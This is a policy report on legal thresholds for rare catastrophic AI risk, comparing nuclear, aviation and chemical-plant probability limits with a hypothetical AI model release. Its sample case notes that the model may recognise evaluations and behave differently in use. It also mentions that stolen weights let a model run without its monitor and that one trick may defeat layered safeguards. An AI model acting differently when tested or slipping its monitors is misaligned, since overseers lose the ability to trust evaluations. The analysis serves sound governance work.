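# Legal thresholds for low-probability catastrophic AI risk

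## What a legal threshold for rare catastrophes has to specify

A legal threshold for catastrophic risk is a rule that sets how likely a rare and very harmful event must be before the law intervenes. Regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and chemical plants have written such rules for decades, some as numbers and some in words like "reasonable" or "practicable". Courts apply similar rules when they decide whether a defendant should have guarded against an unlikely accident. Governments and companies are now trying to write thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI), where the feared events include a biological attack by terrorists using an AI model and an AI system escaping human control.

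At a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu.ai, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In AGORA's copy of the text, each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it chose them. Each also agrees, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below those thresholds. The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that 27 nations had agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds.

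*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviewed the policies that twelve companies published after Seoul and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but didn't say how probable such harm would have to be for the risk to become unacceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Companies often check these thresholds with private tests, so outsiders may have no way to tell whether a model has crossed one.

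### Why rare disasters strain the law

Much safety law has followed accidents. The United States passed its Reclamation Safety of Dams Act in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Behrens and Özcan observe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that several high-risk industries also got their thresholds after harm had occurred.

Regulators also use past accidents to estimate probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, with new drugs. A regulator who worries that a drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, but not how often the drug causes it. Many of the harms feared from frontier AI have never happened. The paper argues that nobody has yet imagined some possible harms, so even the list of events that need a probability is incomplete. A decade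 without disaster also barely helps to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of disaster from a 1 in a million chance, although the first risk is a thousand times the second. Ten years would pass without disaster about 99 times out of 100 in the first case and almost always in the second.

The law usually responds to harm by making whoever caused it pay, on the expectation that this will make people careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this works less well when the harm could exceed the injurer's assets. In its model, an injurer spends *x* on care, and an accident causing a loss *L* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as care rises. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. But an injurer whose assets *y* are less than *L* cannot lose more than *y*. If the injurer must pay for any accident, careful or not, and cares only about average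 cost, it will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead and take too little care. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The shortfall in care is smaller under a negligence rule, because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also raises the possibility of a disaster so disruptive that no working court remains to award damages. Weil still thinks that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can adapt by awarding extra damages after near misses. Suppose an AI system injures 100 people in a clinical trial, and the jury finds that deploying it also ran a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs would collect an extra $20 million.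 The scheme depends on near misses occurring, as Weil concedes, and it requires a jury to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Weil answers that regulators need such an estimate too, and must make it earlier and with less information. That is a fair reply, but the tort scheme would still depend on the jury's estimate.

A threshold also has to account for who bears the risk and who benefits. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gave the example of a dam, which puts the people nearby at risk while people further away share the benefits. Similarly, an AI developer earns revenue from a model, while the risk of an attack falls largely on people who never bought it and may live under another country's law. Consent cannot justify this risk the way it can justify a rock climber's. HSE concluded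 that decisions of this kind should be made through public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes, with experts as advisers.

### Risk, probability and severity

In technical usage, *probability* is the chance that a specified event happens within a specified period, *severity* is the amount of harm it does if it happens, and *risk* is the two taken together. In common speech, "risky" often refers to severity alone. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people has an expected harm of one death a year, the same as an activity that reliably kills one person every year. Few people regard those as the same thing, which is one reason regulators use two different measures.

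*Individual risk* is the yearly probability that an activity kills one particular exposed person. HSE put the individual risk from lightning in Britain at 1 in 10 million. *Societal risk* is the yearly probability that a single event kills at least a given number of people. For a plant next to a village, both may be high. For AI, individual risk can be low while societal risk is high. Suppose a model's release creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and the attack could strike anyone among the world's roughly 8 billion people. The individual risk is then 1 in 8 billion a year, about 800 times smaller than the risk from lightning, so a law that limited only individual risk would allow the release.

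HSE also distinguishes between tolerable and acceptable risks. Society lives with a *tolerable* risk for the sake of some benefit, keeps it under review and reduces it where it can. An *acceptable* risk is one that people take more or less as it stands. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) also has a counterpart to the "intolerable" risks of the Seoul commitments. It rules out some risks whatever their benefits, unless the activity is changed to bring them down.

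### Five things to settle

A workable legal threshold has to specify what it measures, what level is too high, what proof it requires and from whom, who decides whether it has been crossed, and what happens if it has. Without these details, no one could apply a rule such as "the risk must not be too high."

Defining what a threshold should measure is difficult. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the choices: the type of harm, the period, the place, the kind of causation that counts, and the baseline for comparison. Each choice can change the outcome. A twelve-month period suits a company's business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would fall outside it. American nuclear regulators count individual risk within one mile of a plant and societal risk within fifty miles, but a model that people can use from anywhere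 has no equivalent boundary. The minimum test for causation is that the harm would not have occurred but for the model. Many marginal contributions would meet that test, so a rule needs a further cut-off.

The baseline, the level from which an increase in risk is measured, is the hardest part to specify. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually measure the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers variously compare their models with human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline rises with every release, the total risk can keep growing even though each increase looks small. For example, ten releases that each add 0.09 percentage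 points of yearly risk all pass a limit of 0.1 points per release, but together they add about 0.9 points. A rule can also measure a proxy for risk. A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do, and a *compute threshold* is based on the amount of computation used to train it.

The threshold's level is a value judgement and can't be found by measurement. Regulators have set it by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. According to Koessler and colleagues, most copied other industries. Copying gives no single answer for large disasters, because the yearly probability that regulators accept for an event killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

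A legal threshold has to specify the standard and burden of proof as well as the maximum risk. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year leaves open how sure the decision-maker must be that the true risk is below it, and who loses when the evidence is too thin to tell. Thin evidence keeps a model off the market if the company has to prove safety, but allows its release if the regulator has to prove danger. Behrens and Özcan found that the developer or operator bears the burden in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, while AI relies mostly on self-governance and voluntary promises.

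They found a similar divide over who decides. In the four older industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk. Under the Seoul text, companies set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include home governments "as appropriate". This arrangement is weak because a company that both sets the limit and estimates the risk can adjust either one until the estimate falls within the limit. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, but want companies to start experimenting with thresholds immediately.

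Finally, the law has to specify what happens when a threshold is crossed. Crossing a *trigger* starts a duty, such as notifying the regulator or running more tests. Crossing an *acceptance limit* makes the activity impermissible unless the risk is reduced. A law can use both, with the trigger set lower. A false alarm at a trigger causes some unnecessary testing and delay, while one at an acceptance limit keeps a useful product from everyone who would have benefited from it. Evidence too weak to justify a ban can therefore still justify a trigger. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that, while estimates of AI risk remain unreliable, they should inform decisions but not determine them.

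### Rules and standards

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, specifies in advance what the law requires. A *standard*, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves that to whoever later judges the conduct. Both triggers and limits can take either form. For example, "report any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation" is a trigger written as a rule, and "do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk" is an acceptance limit written as a standard.

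Standards can be applied to facts that nobody foresaw, which is useful in a fast-moving field, but they rely on decided cases to show what they require. Drivers know roughly what reasonable care means because courts have judged a great many collisions. There is no comparable set of cases on AI catastrophes. Rules don't depend on past cases in this way, but a numerical limit is only as reliable as the estimate compared with it, and Koessler and colleagues warn that such limits reward companies for producing artificially low estimates. Despite its experience with numbers, HSE proposed numerical criteria for only very limited categories of risk.

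The company frameworks written after Seoul mostly use open-ended thresholds. Many refer to "meaningful uplift", where *uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using a model. The phrase describes a real danger, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) grants, but it lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time. None of the twelve companies had committed to a requirement like that. Courts normally give meaning to legal standards this loose, but no court does so for the company frameworks.

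### A sample case

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a new AI model. Five experts each estimate how much releasing it would raise the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

| Expert | Added yearly probability | As odds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
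| D | 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| E | 5% | 1 in 20 | 50 |

The model does well on written biology tests. Nobody has run a trial in which novices attempt the laboratory work with its help, so it is unknown how much the model would help an unskilled attacker. During evaluations, the model's output often mentions that it may be under test, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

The highest estimate is 50,000 times the lowest. Three of the experts put the model's risk above a limit of 0.01% a year, one puts it exactly at the limit, and one puts it far below. How to combine the five estimates into a single figure is also disputed. For each form of threshold, from the nuclear engineer's number to the judge's "reasonable care", this report will use these facts to ask whether it would permit the release, forbid it, or require the company to find out more first.

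## Numerical probability limits in nuclear and aviation safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted numerical goals for the risk of reactor accidents in 1986. Congress had not asked for numbers; the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety and left the regulator to define that. For two decades, engineers designed reactors to withstand a list of hypothetical accidents, using pessimistic assumptions. Nobody quantified the remaining risk, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. There was no method for doing so until a landmark study of reactor accidents in 1975.

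After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards urged it to consider numerical goals and drafted a trial set. The NRC tested its own version for two years before settling the policy. It first stated two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. It then attached two numerical objectives:

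- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. (The trial version had used fifty miles.)

The Commission chose the 0.1% figure by judgement. It thought people living near a plant would have no special concern about a risk that low, and added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

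### From percentages to working limits

Converting the percentages into probabilities requires background death rates. The NRC has used 2 in 1,000 a year for cancer and 5 in 10,000 a year for accidents, a figure from the 1970s, when road deaths made up about half of accidental deaths. Multiplying each rate by 0.001 gives limits on individual risk of 2 in 1 million a year for cancer and 5 in 10 million a year for accidents.

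Those limits are hard to apply directly, because a regulator would have to calculate how many people each possible accident would kill. NRC staff therefore used limits on *core damage*, which is severe damage to the reactor's fuel, and on a *large early release*, which is a big escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains how the staff derived these two limits using accident data from one plant, Surry in Virginia.

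| Step | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk per person per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Limit on individual risk (0.1% of background) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Chance that the chosen worst-case accident kills a given person nearby | 3% | 0.4% |
| Implied limit on the event (limit divided by chance) | 1.67 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Working limit per reactor-year, rounded down | 1 in 100,000 for a large early release | 1 in 10,000 for core damage |

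The division works because a person near the plant dies only if the accident happens and then kills them. If the accident has a 3% chance of killing them, its frequency can be about 33 times the limit on their risk of death.

The derivation is cautious because it treats every accident as the chosen worst case, although at Surry the accident used for the cancer column contributed less than 0.2% of the plant's cancer risk. The derivation also came after the number it appears to produce. The advisory committee had proposed 1 in 10,000 as a goal for large-scale fuel melting in 1980. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, defended a similar limit in 1981, arguing that the country's reactors would then have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island only about once in several decades. For 100 reactors, 1 in 10,000 a year means one core damage accident per century on average.

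The 1986 policy suggested another working limit, that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. In 1993 the staff reported that any definition they tried would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve, and the Commission let them stop looking for one. Proxy limits need to be checked against the harm they stand for, even for a harm as well studied as radiation injury.

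### Probabilistic risk assessment

A few decades without an accident are not enough to show that a plant meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. *Probabilistic risk assessment* therefore estimates the probability of an accident from smaller events that happen often enough to count. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A *fault tree* works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

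Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. The fault tree also includes a maintenance error that disables both at once, with a probability of 0.1%. Adding the two gives about 0.14%. The event tree then asks whether operators restore power before the fuel overheats, and they fail one time in ten. The yearly probability of core damage by this route is:

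0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007, or 7 in a million.

If the containment building then fails early in one case out of ten, the probability of a large early release by this route is 7 in 10 million. Analysts repeat this calculation for every route they can identify and compare the totals with the working limits. In this example the shared maintenance error causes more than two thirds of the risk, so an analyst who left it out would have reported the probability of core damage as 2 in a million instead of 7 in a million.

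The results depend heavily on such choices. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, described two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same design and owner. An accident at Watts Bar was originally calculated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, but after recalculation the ratio was two. The advisory committee had warned in 1987 that data vary, that analysts understand some of the physics imperfectly and that no analysis can be complete. It still expected the NRC to make more consistent decisions with the numbers than without them.

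### Goals beside a binding standard

The NRC adopted the core damage figure as a benchmark, although Behrens and Özcan describe it as something American operators must demonstrate. NRC staff have written that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", and the Commission decided in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The binding standard remains adequate protection. The NRC judges this plant by plant and presumes that a plant meets the standard if it complies with the agency's detailed rules.

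The NRC still uses the numbers to judge whether its rules, taken together, make reactors safe enough, and to help decide when to order improvements at existing plants beyond what adequate protection requires. Such an order must bring a substantial gain in safety at a justified cost. A change that cuts the yearly probability of core damage by 1 in 10,000 or more clearly counts as substantial, and the staff then weigh its costs and benefits. When an operator asks to change its licence, the NRC expects a plant above the large-release benchmark to propose only changes that do not increase that risk. In these uses, the number triggers closer scrutiny. The Commission declined to revise the policy in 2001, and the text has not changed since 1986.

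The NRC's new licensing route, Part 53, gives risk assessment a larger role but sets no numerical risk limit. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* traces the route, published on 30 March 2026, partly to a 2019 Act of Congress. Risk assessment is central to Part 53 but largely complementary under the older routes, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings*. For accidents outside the standard design set, applicants must measure total risk and meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC, according to the eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*. Applicants therefore propose the risk measure and the level to meet, and the NRC accepts or rejects them.

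Part 53 keeps a limit on consequences for design-basis accidents. The design must keep the dose at the edge of the site's exclusion area below 25 rem over two hours (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). That is about a twentieth of the dose of radiation that kills quickly.

President Trump ordered a wider overhaul in May 2025 through Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to adopt, where feasible, "determinate and data-backed thresholds" that focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would sort possible accidents by how often their initiating event occurs. Accidents in the rarer category would get less demanding analysis, and developers could exclude some as non-credible. The cut-off numbers would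 be in guidance, so a developer could justify a different approach without seeking an exemption. The proposal would also allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the benefits and risks to society justified it.

The 1986 safety goals limit the total risk from a plant, while these cut-offs on initiating events determine which accidents an analyst must study. Many events, each just below a cut-off, can add up to a substantial risk. The NRC chose initiating events because a cut-off based on complete accident sequences would typically force developers to produce a full risk assessment, which the older rules do not require.

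The agency was more reluctant to adopt a simple cut-off for radiation doses. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency considered and rejected a "go/no-go" system based entirely on fixed dose limits in a separate proposal that month. It kept the model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators use numerical probability limits when approving aircraft designs. American and European rules require that any failure condition likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million for "hazardous" failures and one in 100,000 for "major" ones, such as a failure that significantly increases the crew's workload.

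Aviation regulators derived their strictest limit, one in a billion per flight hour, from the accident record. Airliners had been suffering a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore set a target of one in 10 million per flight hour for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each a hundredth of the total.

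A billion flight hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flying, so manufacturers can't test for the limit directly. They rely instead on component records and redundancy. If three independent channels each fail once per 1,000 flight hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, such as a shared software error, the combined rate is about one in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times the limit. This is why engineers use different designs for backup systems, and why the rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

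Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore did not apply, and Boeing let the software rely on one sensor at a time. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had activated the software without simulating the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots never faced the confusing alerts that came with that failure in the accidents.

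The classification determined which limit applied, and it rested on a prediction about human behaviour, so better data on sensor failures would not have corrected the mistake. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the aircraft was not fixed, but it allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

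### A limit for a harm with no record

Aircraft and reactors have accident records, but no such record exists for samples brought back from Mars. Nobody knows whether Mars has life, or whether Martian organisms could harm life on Earth. In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group nevertheless recommended that the probability of releasing a single unsterilised particle of Martian material, 0.01 micrometres or larger, should be below one in a million. A 0.01-micrometre particle is much smaller than any known free-living microbe.

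The limit applies to a failure of containment, which engineers can study by testing seals and dropping containers. It does not require an estimate of how likely a Martian organism is to cause a disaster, which nobody can give. The drawback is that the limit is equally strict whether the sample is sterile or deadly. A similar limit could apply to the theft of an AI model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model. It would be less useful for the risk of an attack by an ordinary user, because the company releases the model so that people outside can use it.

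### The sample case under an individual limit

If a regulator applied the NRC's limit for prompt death, 5 in 10 million a year, to the sample case, Expert C's estimate would fall well below it. Spread over the world's population, that estimate gives each person a risk of 1 in 8 billion a year, or 1/4,000 of the limit. Even Expert E's estimate of 5% gives each person a risk of 1/80 of the limit.

At a yearly probability of 0.1%, the model would reach the limit only if the attack killed 4 million people:

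0.001 × 4,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million.

Probability hardly matters here. A model that was certain to cause one attack killing 1,000 people every year would also pass.

The limit gives this result because it was designed for people who live near a hazard. If 2,000 people live within a mile of a reactor, an annual risk of 5 in 10 million each means one expected death in a thousand years. Applied to everyone on Earth, the same limit allows 4,000 expected deaths a year. Applying the limit to a smaller area can reverse the result. If the attack could strike only one city of a million people, Expert C's estimate would give each resident a risk of 1 in a million, twice the limit. The sample case doesn't specify which area to use.

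The NRC's advisers pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective limits individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people an accident affects. Their 1980 proposal had included limits on total deaths, with some extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once. The 1986 policy has no numerical limit of that kind, although chemical regulators in some countries use one.

The NRC's working limits would give a very different result for the model, because they apply to the event itself, without dividing the harm by the population. If the regulator gave an attack killing 1,000 people the same limit as a large early release, 1 in 100,000 a year, only Expert A's estimate would pass. But that number was derived from the chance that a release at Surry would kill somebody living nearby, so a regulator would need to derive a new one for a biological attack.

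Aviation's limit would also be hard to apply to AI, since a model has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour. If people used a model for a billion hours a year, a limit of one in a billion per hour would permit an average of one catastrophe a year from each failure condition.

### Whether risk assessment can work for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI developers should adopt a modified version of the probabilistic risk assessment used in the nuclear industry. They say current assessments test a selection of familiar dangers and leave important assumptions undocumented. Under their proposal, assessors systematically list a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and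 record the evidence and reasoning behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. The best argument for the proposal is that companies already make decisions that depend on these probabilities, and writing them down lets other people find the mistakes.

The traditional method assumes that analysts can list the ways a system fails. Reactor engineers had to extend their already long list after operating experience revealed new problems, such as a complete loss of alternating current. The list for AI draws on less experience and is harder to complete. Wisakanto and colleagues compare a modern AI system to a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation", and concede that it may fail in ways that no diagram contains.

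The sample case adds a human attacker, who can look for routes the analyst missed. The NRC excluded sabotage from its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A regulator that applied the nuclear limits to AI misuse would be using them for the kind of event the NRC left out.

Component data are also scarce. Engineers can count how often diesel generators fail to start, but a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge. The steps of an attack are easier to separate. Expert C might reach 0.1% by supposing that two groups a year try to use the model for an attack, that one in ten gets past its safeguards, that one in twenty of those succeeds in the laboratory because of the model's help, and that one in ten of the resulting attacks kills 1,000 people:

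2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The company can measure part of this by paying testers to attack the safeguards, although the model may detect the tests. The probability for the laboratory step is a guess, because nobody has run a trial with novices. The total falls to 1 in 100,000 if the true figure for that step is 1 in 2,000, and rises to 1 in 100 if it is 1 in 2. The final probability is not reliable enough to decide whether to release the model, but the calculation shows that a trial with novices would improve the estimate most.

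Multiplying failure rates also requires barriers that fail independently. Part 53, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, defines *defence in depth* as two or more "independent and redundant layers", so that safety never depends on one layer alone. AI companies use layers too, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running a second model to monitor its answers. If both models learned from similar data, one trick may defeat both. Diesel generators sometimes share a weakness by accident, but AI safeguards face attackers who search for one. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the monitor.

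Broad probability bands cannot fill these gaps, because an estimate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year does not show whether a model meets a limit of 1 in 5,000. In 1990 the NRC decided that its own estimates were too uncertain to be licensing requirements, even though it had far better data than exist for AI models. That is a strong reason not to base the decision to release an AI model on a calculated probability alone. A regulator could still require the calculation and use it to decide which tests the company must run. In the sample case, it would require the laboratory trial before release.

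## Chemical plants: limits that tighten as the death toll rises

A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people an accident would kill at once. Chemical regulators in the Netherlands and Britain have added limits under which the more people an accident would kill, the less often it may happen. They plot these limits on a graph called an F-N curve.

### Drawing an F-N curve

An *F-N curve* shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant stores chlorine near a town, and its engineers have identified four possible accidents.

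| Accident | Deaths | Times per million years | Times per million years that at least this many die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hose leak | 3 | 100 | 101.3 |
| Pipe rupture | 20 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Tank failure by day | 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Tank failure at night | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up the frequencies from the bottom row upward. An accident that kills 200 people also kills at least 50, so the entry for 50 deaths is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Plotting this column against the number of deaths gives a staircase that descends to the right. Each major division on either axis multiplies the value by ten, because otherwise the rare accidents would be too close to zero to see.

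The regulator then draws a limit line on the same graph, and a plant meets the limit if its curve never rises above the line. Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk threshold can consist of one or several pairs of probability and severity. An F-N line gives a pair for every death toll.

### The slope

Most limit lines have the form F = C/N^α. The constant C sets the height of the line, and −α is its slope on the graph.

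At a slope of −1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same everywhere on the line. For example, an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years and one that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years both average one death a century. At a slope of −2, the larger accident must be a hundred times rarer, so the line permits fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

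Under the steeper slope, one large accident counts as worse than several small ones that kill the same number of people in total. One reason for this is that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community and turn the public against an industry. But dying in a large accident is no worse for the victim than dying in a small one, and money spent on preventing rare disasters could often save more people elsewhere. At the chlorine plant, hose leaks cause about 86% of the expected deaths. Halving the leaks would save 150 lives per million years, while eliminating the night-time tank failure would save 20.

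According to *How safe is safe enough?*, the Dutch F-N criteria for hazardous industry give extra weight to deaths in large accidents, but the cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences weigh every death equally.

### The Dutch guide value

Dutch law also limits individual risk, which it measures for an imaginary person who stands unprotected at one spot outside the site all year. For homes, schools and hospitals, the limit is 1 in a million a year. This limit is binding, so an authority may grant a permit only if the activity meets it, according to the law firm Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*.

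*Group risk* is the yearly probability that an accident kills ten or more people who have no part in the activity. The Dutch guide value for it is 0.001 divided by N squared, where N is the number of deaths. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), the permit policy of the province that includes Rotterdam, gives the value as 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000. The chlorine plant would meet the guide value at 20 and 50 deaths. At 200 deaths, its frequency of 0.1 per million years would be four times the guide value of 0.025 per million years.

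The guide value has never been a hard limit. A Dutch minister defined it in 1993 as something for authorities to consider when deciding whether a development is acceptable, and they could exceed it if they gave reasons.

Under the Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, national rules no longer prescribe the F-N curve, but permit authorities must still take account of the chance that ten or more people die, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains. The Act introduced *focus areas*, zones around a hazardous activity where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Around one type of gas tank, the explosion zone extends 160 metres. Authorities that allow homes or other vulnerable buildings inside a focus area must ensure that people there are protected.

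Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials, attributes the change to an evaluation which found that the F-N curve and its vocabulary did not fit how administrators and citizens thought about risk. The new zones still depend on a probability. Under the design it describes, they extended to the farthest point at which an accident more likely than 1 in a billion a year could kill people indoors. Officials were still discussing whether to raise that threshold to 1 in 100 million.

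Some authorities have kept the guide value in their own policies, including Zuid-Holland from the day the Act took effect and the city of Rotterdam from January 2026 (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording*, 2026). If a plant in Zuid-Holland exceeds the value, its group risk is recalculated, first without workers at certain neighbouring hazardous sites, and then with extra safety measures and the design that has the lowest group risk. If the result is still too high, the provincial executive makes a reasoned decision on whether to accept it.

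*Gezondheid en milieu* (2023), a letter from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat to the Dutch parliament, attributes the country's small number of major incidents partly to its risk-based policy. The policy may have helped, but such accidents are rare anyway, so the record is weak evidence for any particular limit.

### The British criterion

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed a single limit, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the assessment of a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

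To apply the criterion to other death tolls, a regulator has to choose a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was for inspectors who assess the safety reports that operators of the most hazardous sites must submit. It assumed a slope of −1, so annual frequency times deaths is always 0.01, and an accident killing 200 people may happen at most 50 times per million years. The chlorine plant's figure of 0.1 per million years is far below that.

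The same guidance stated that HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks, but encouraged operators to take cheap measures voluntarily and to make larger improvements when they replaced old equipment. The enforceable duty was to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The guidance also told inspectors to rely mainly on expected deaths, because researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight in the calculations. HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard installations exceeded the 1 in 5,000 criterion, on a measure that counted people harmed.

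HSE is stricter about new housing near a plant because refusing permission costs much less than altering existing buildings and equipment. Its advice to planning authorities starts from individual risk. In 2001 it generally advised against significant housing developments where that risk exceeded 10 in a million a year, and did not object on safety grounds where it was below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it looked more closely at the size of the development and the number and vulnerability of its residents.

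### What EU law leaves open

The European Union regulates major chemical hazards through *Directive 2012/18/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2012). It is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The directive requires member states to control the siting of new plants, changes to existing ones and new development nearby. Their policies must take account of the long-term need for "appropriate safety distances" between plants and places where people live or gather. Operators must give planners enough information about the risks to make their decisions.

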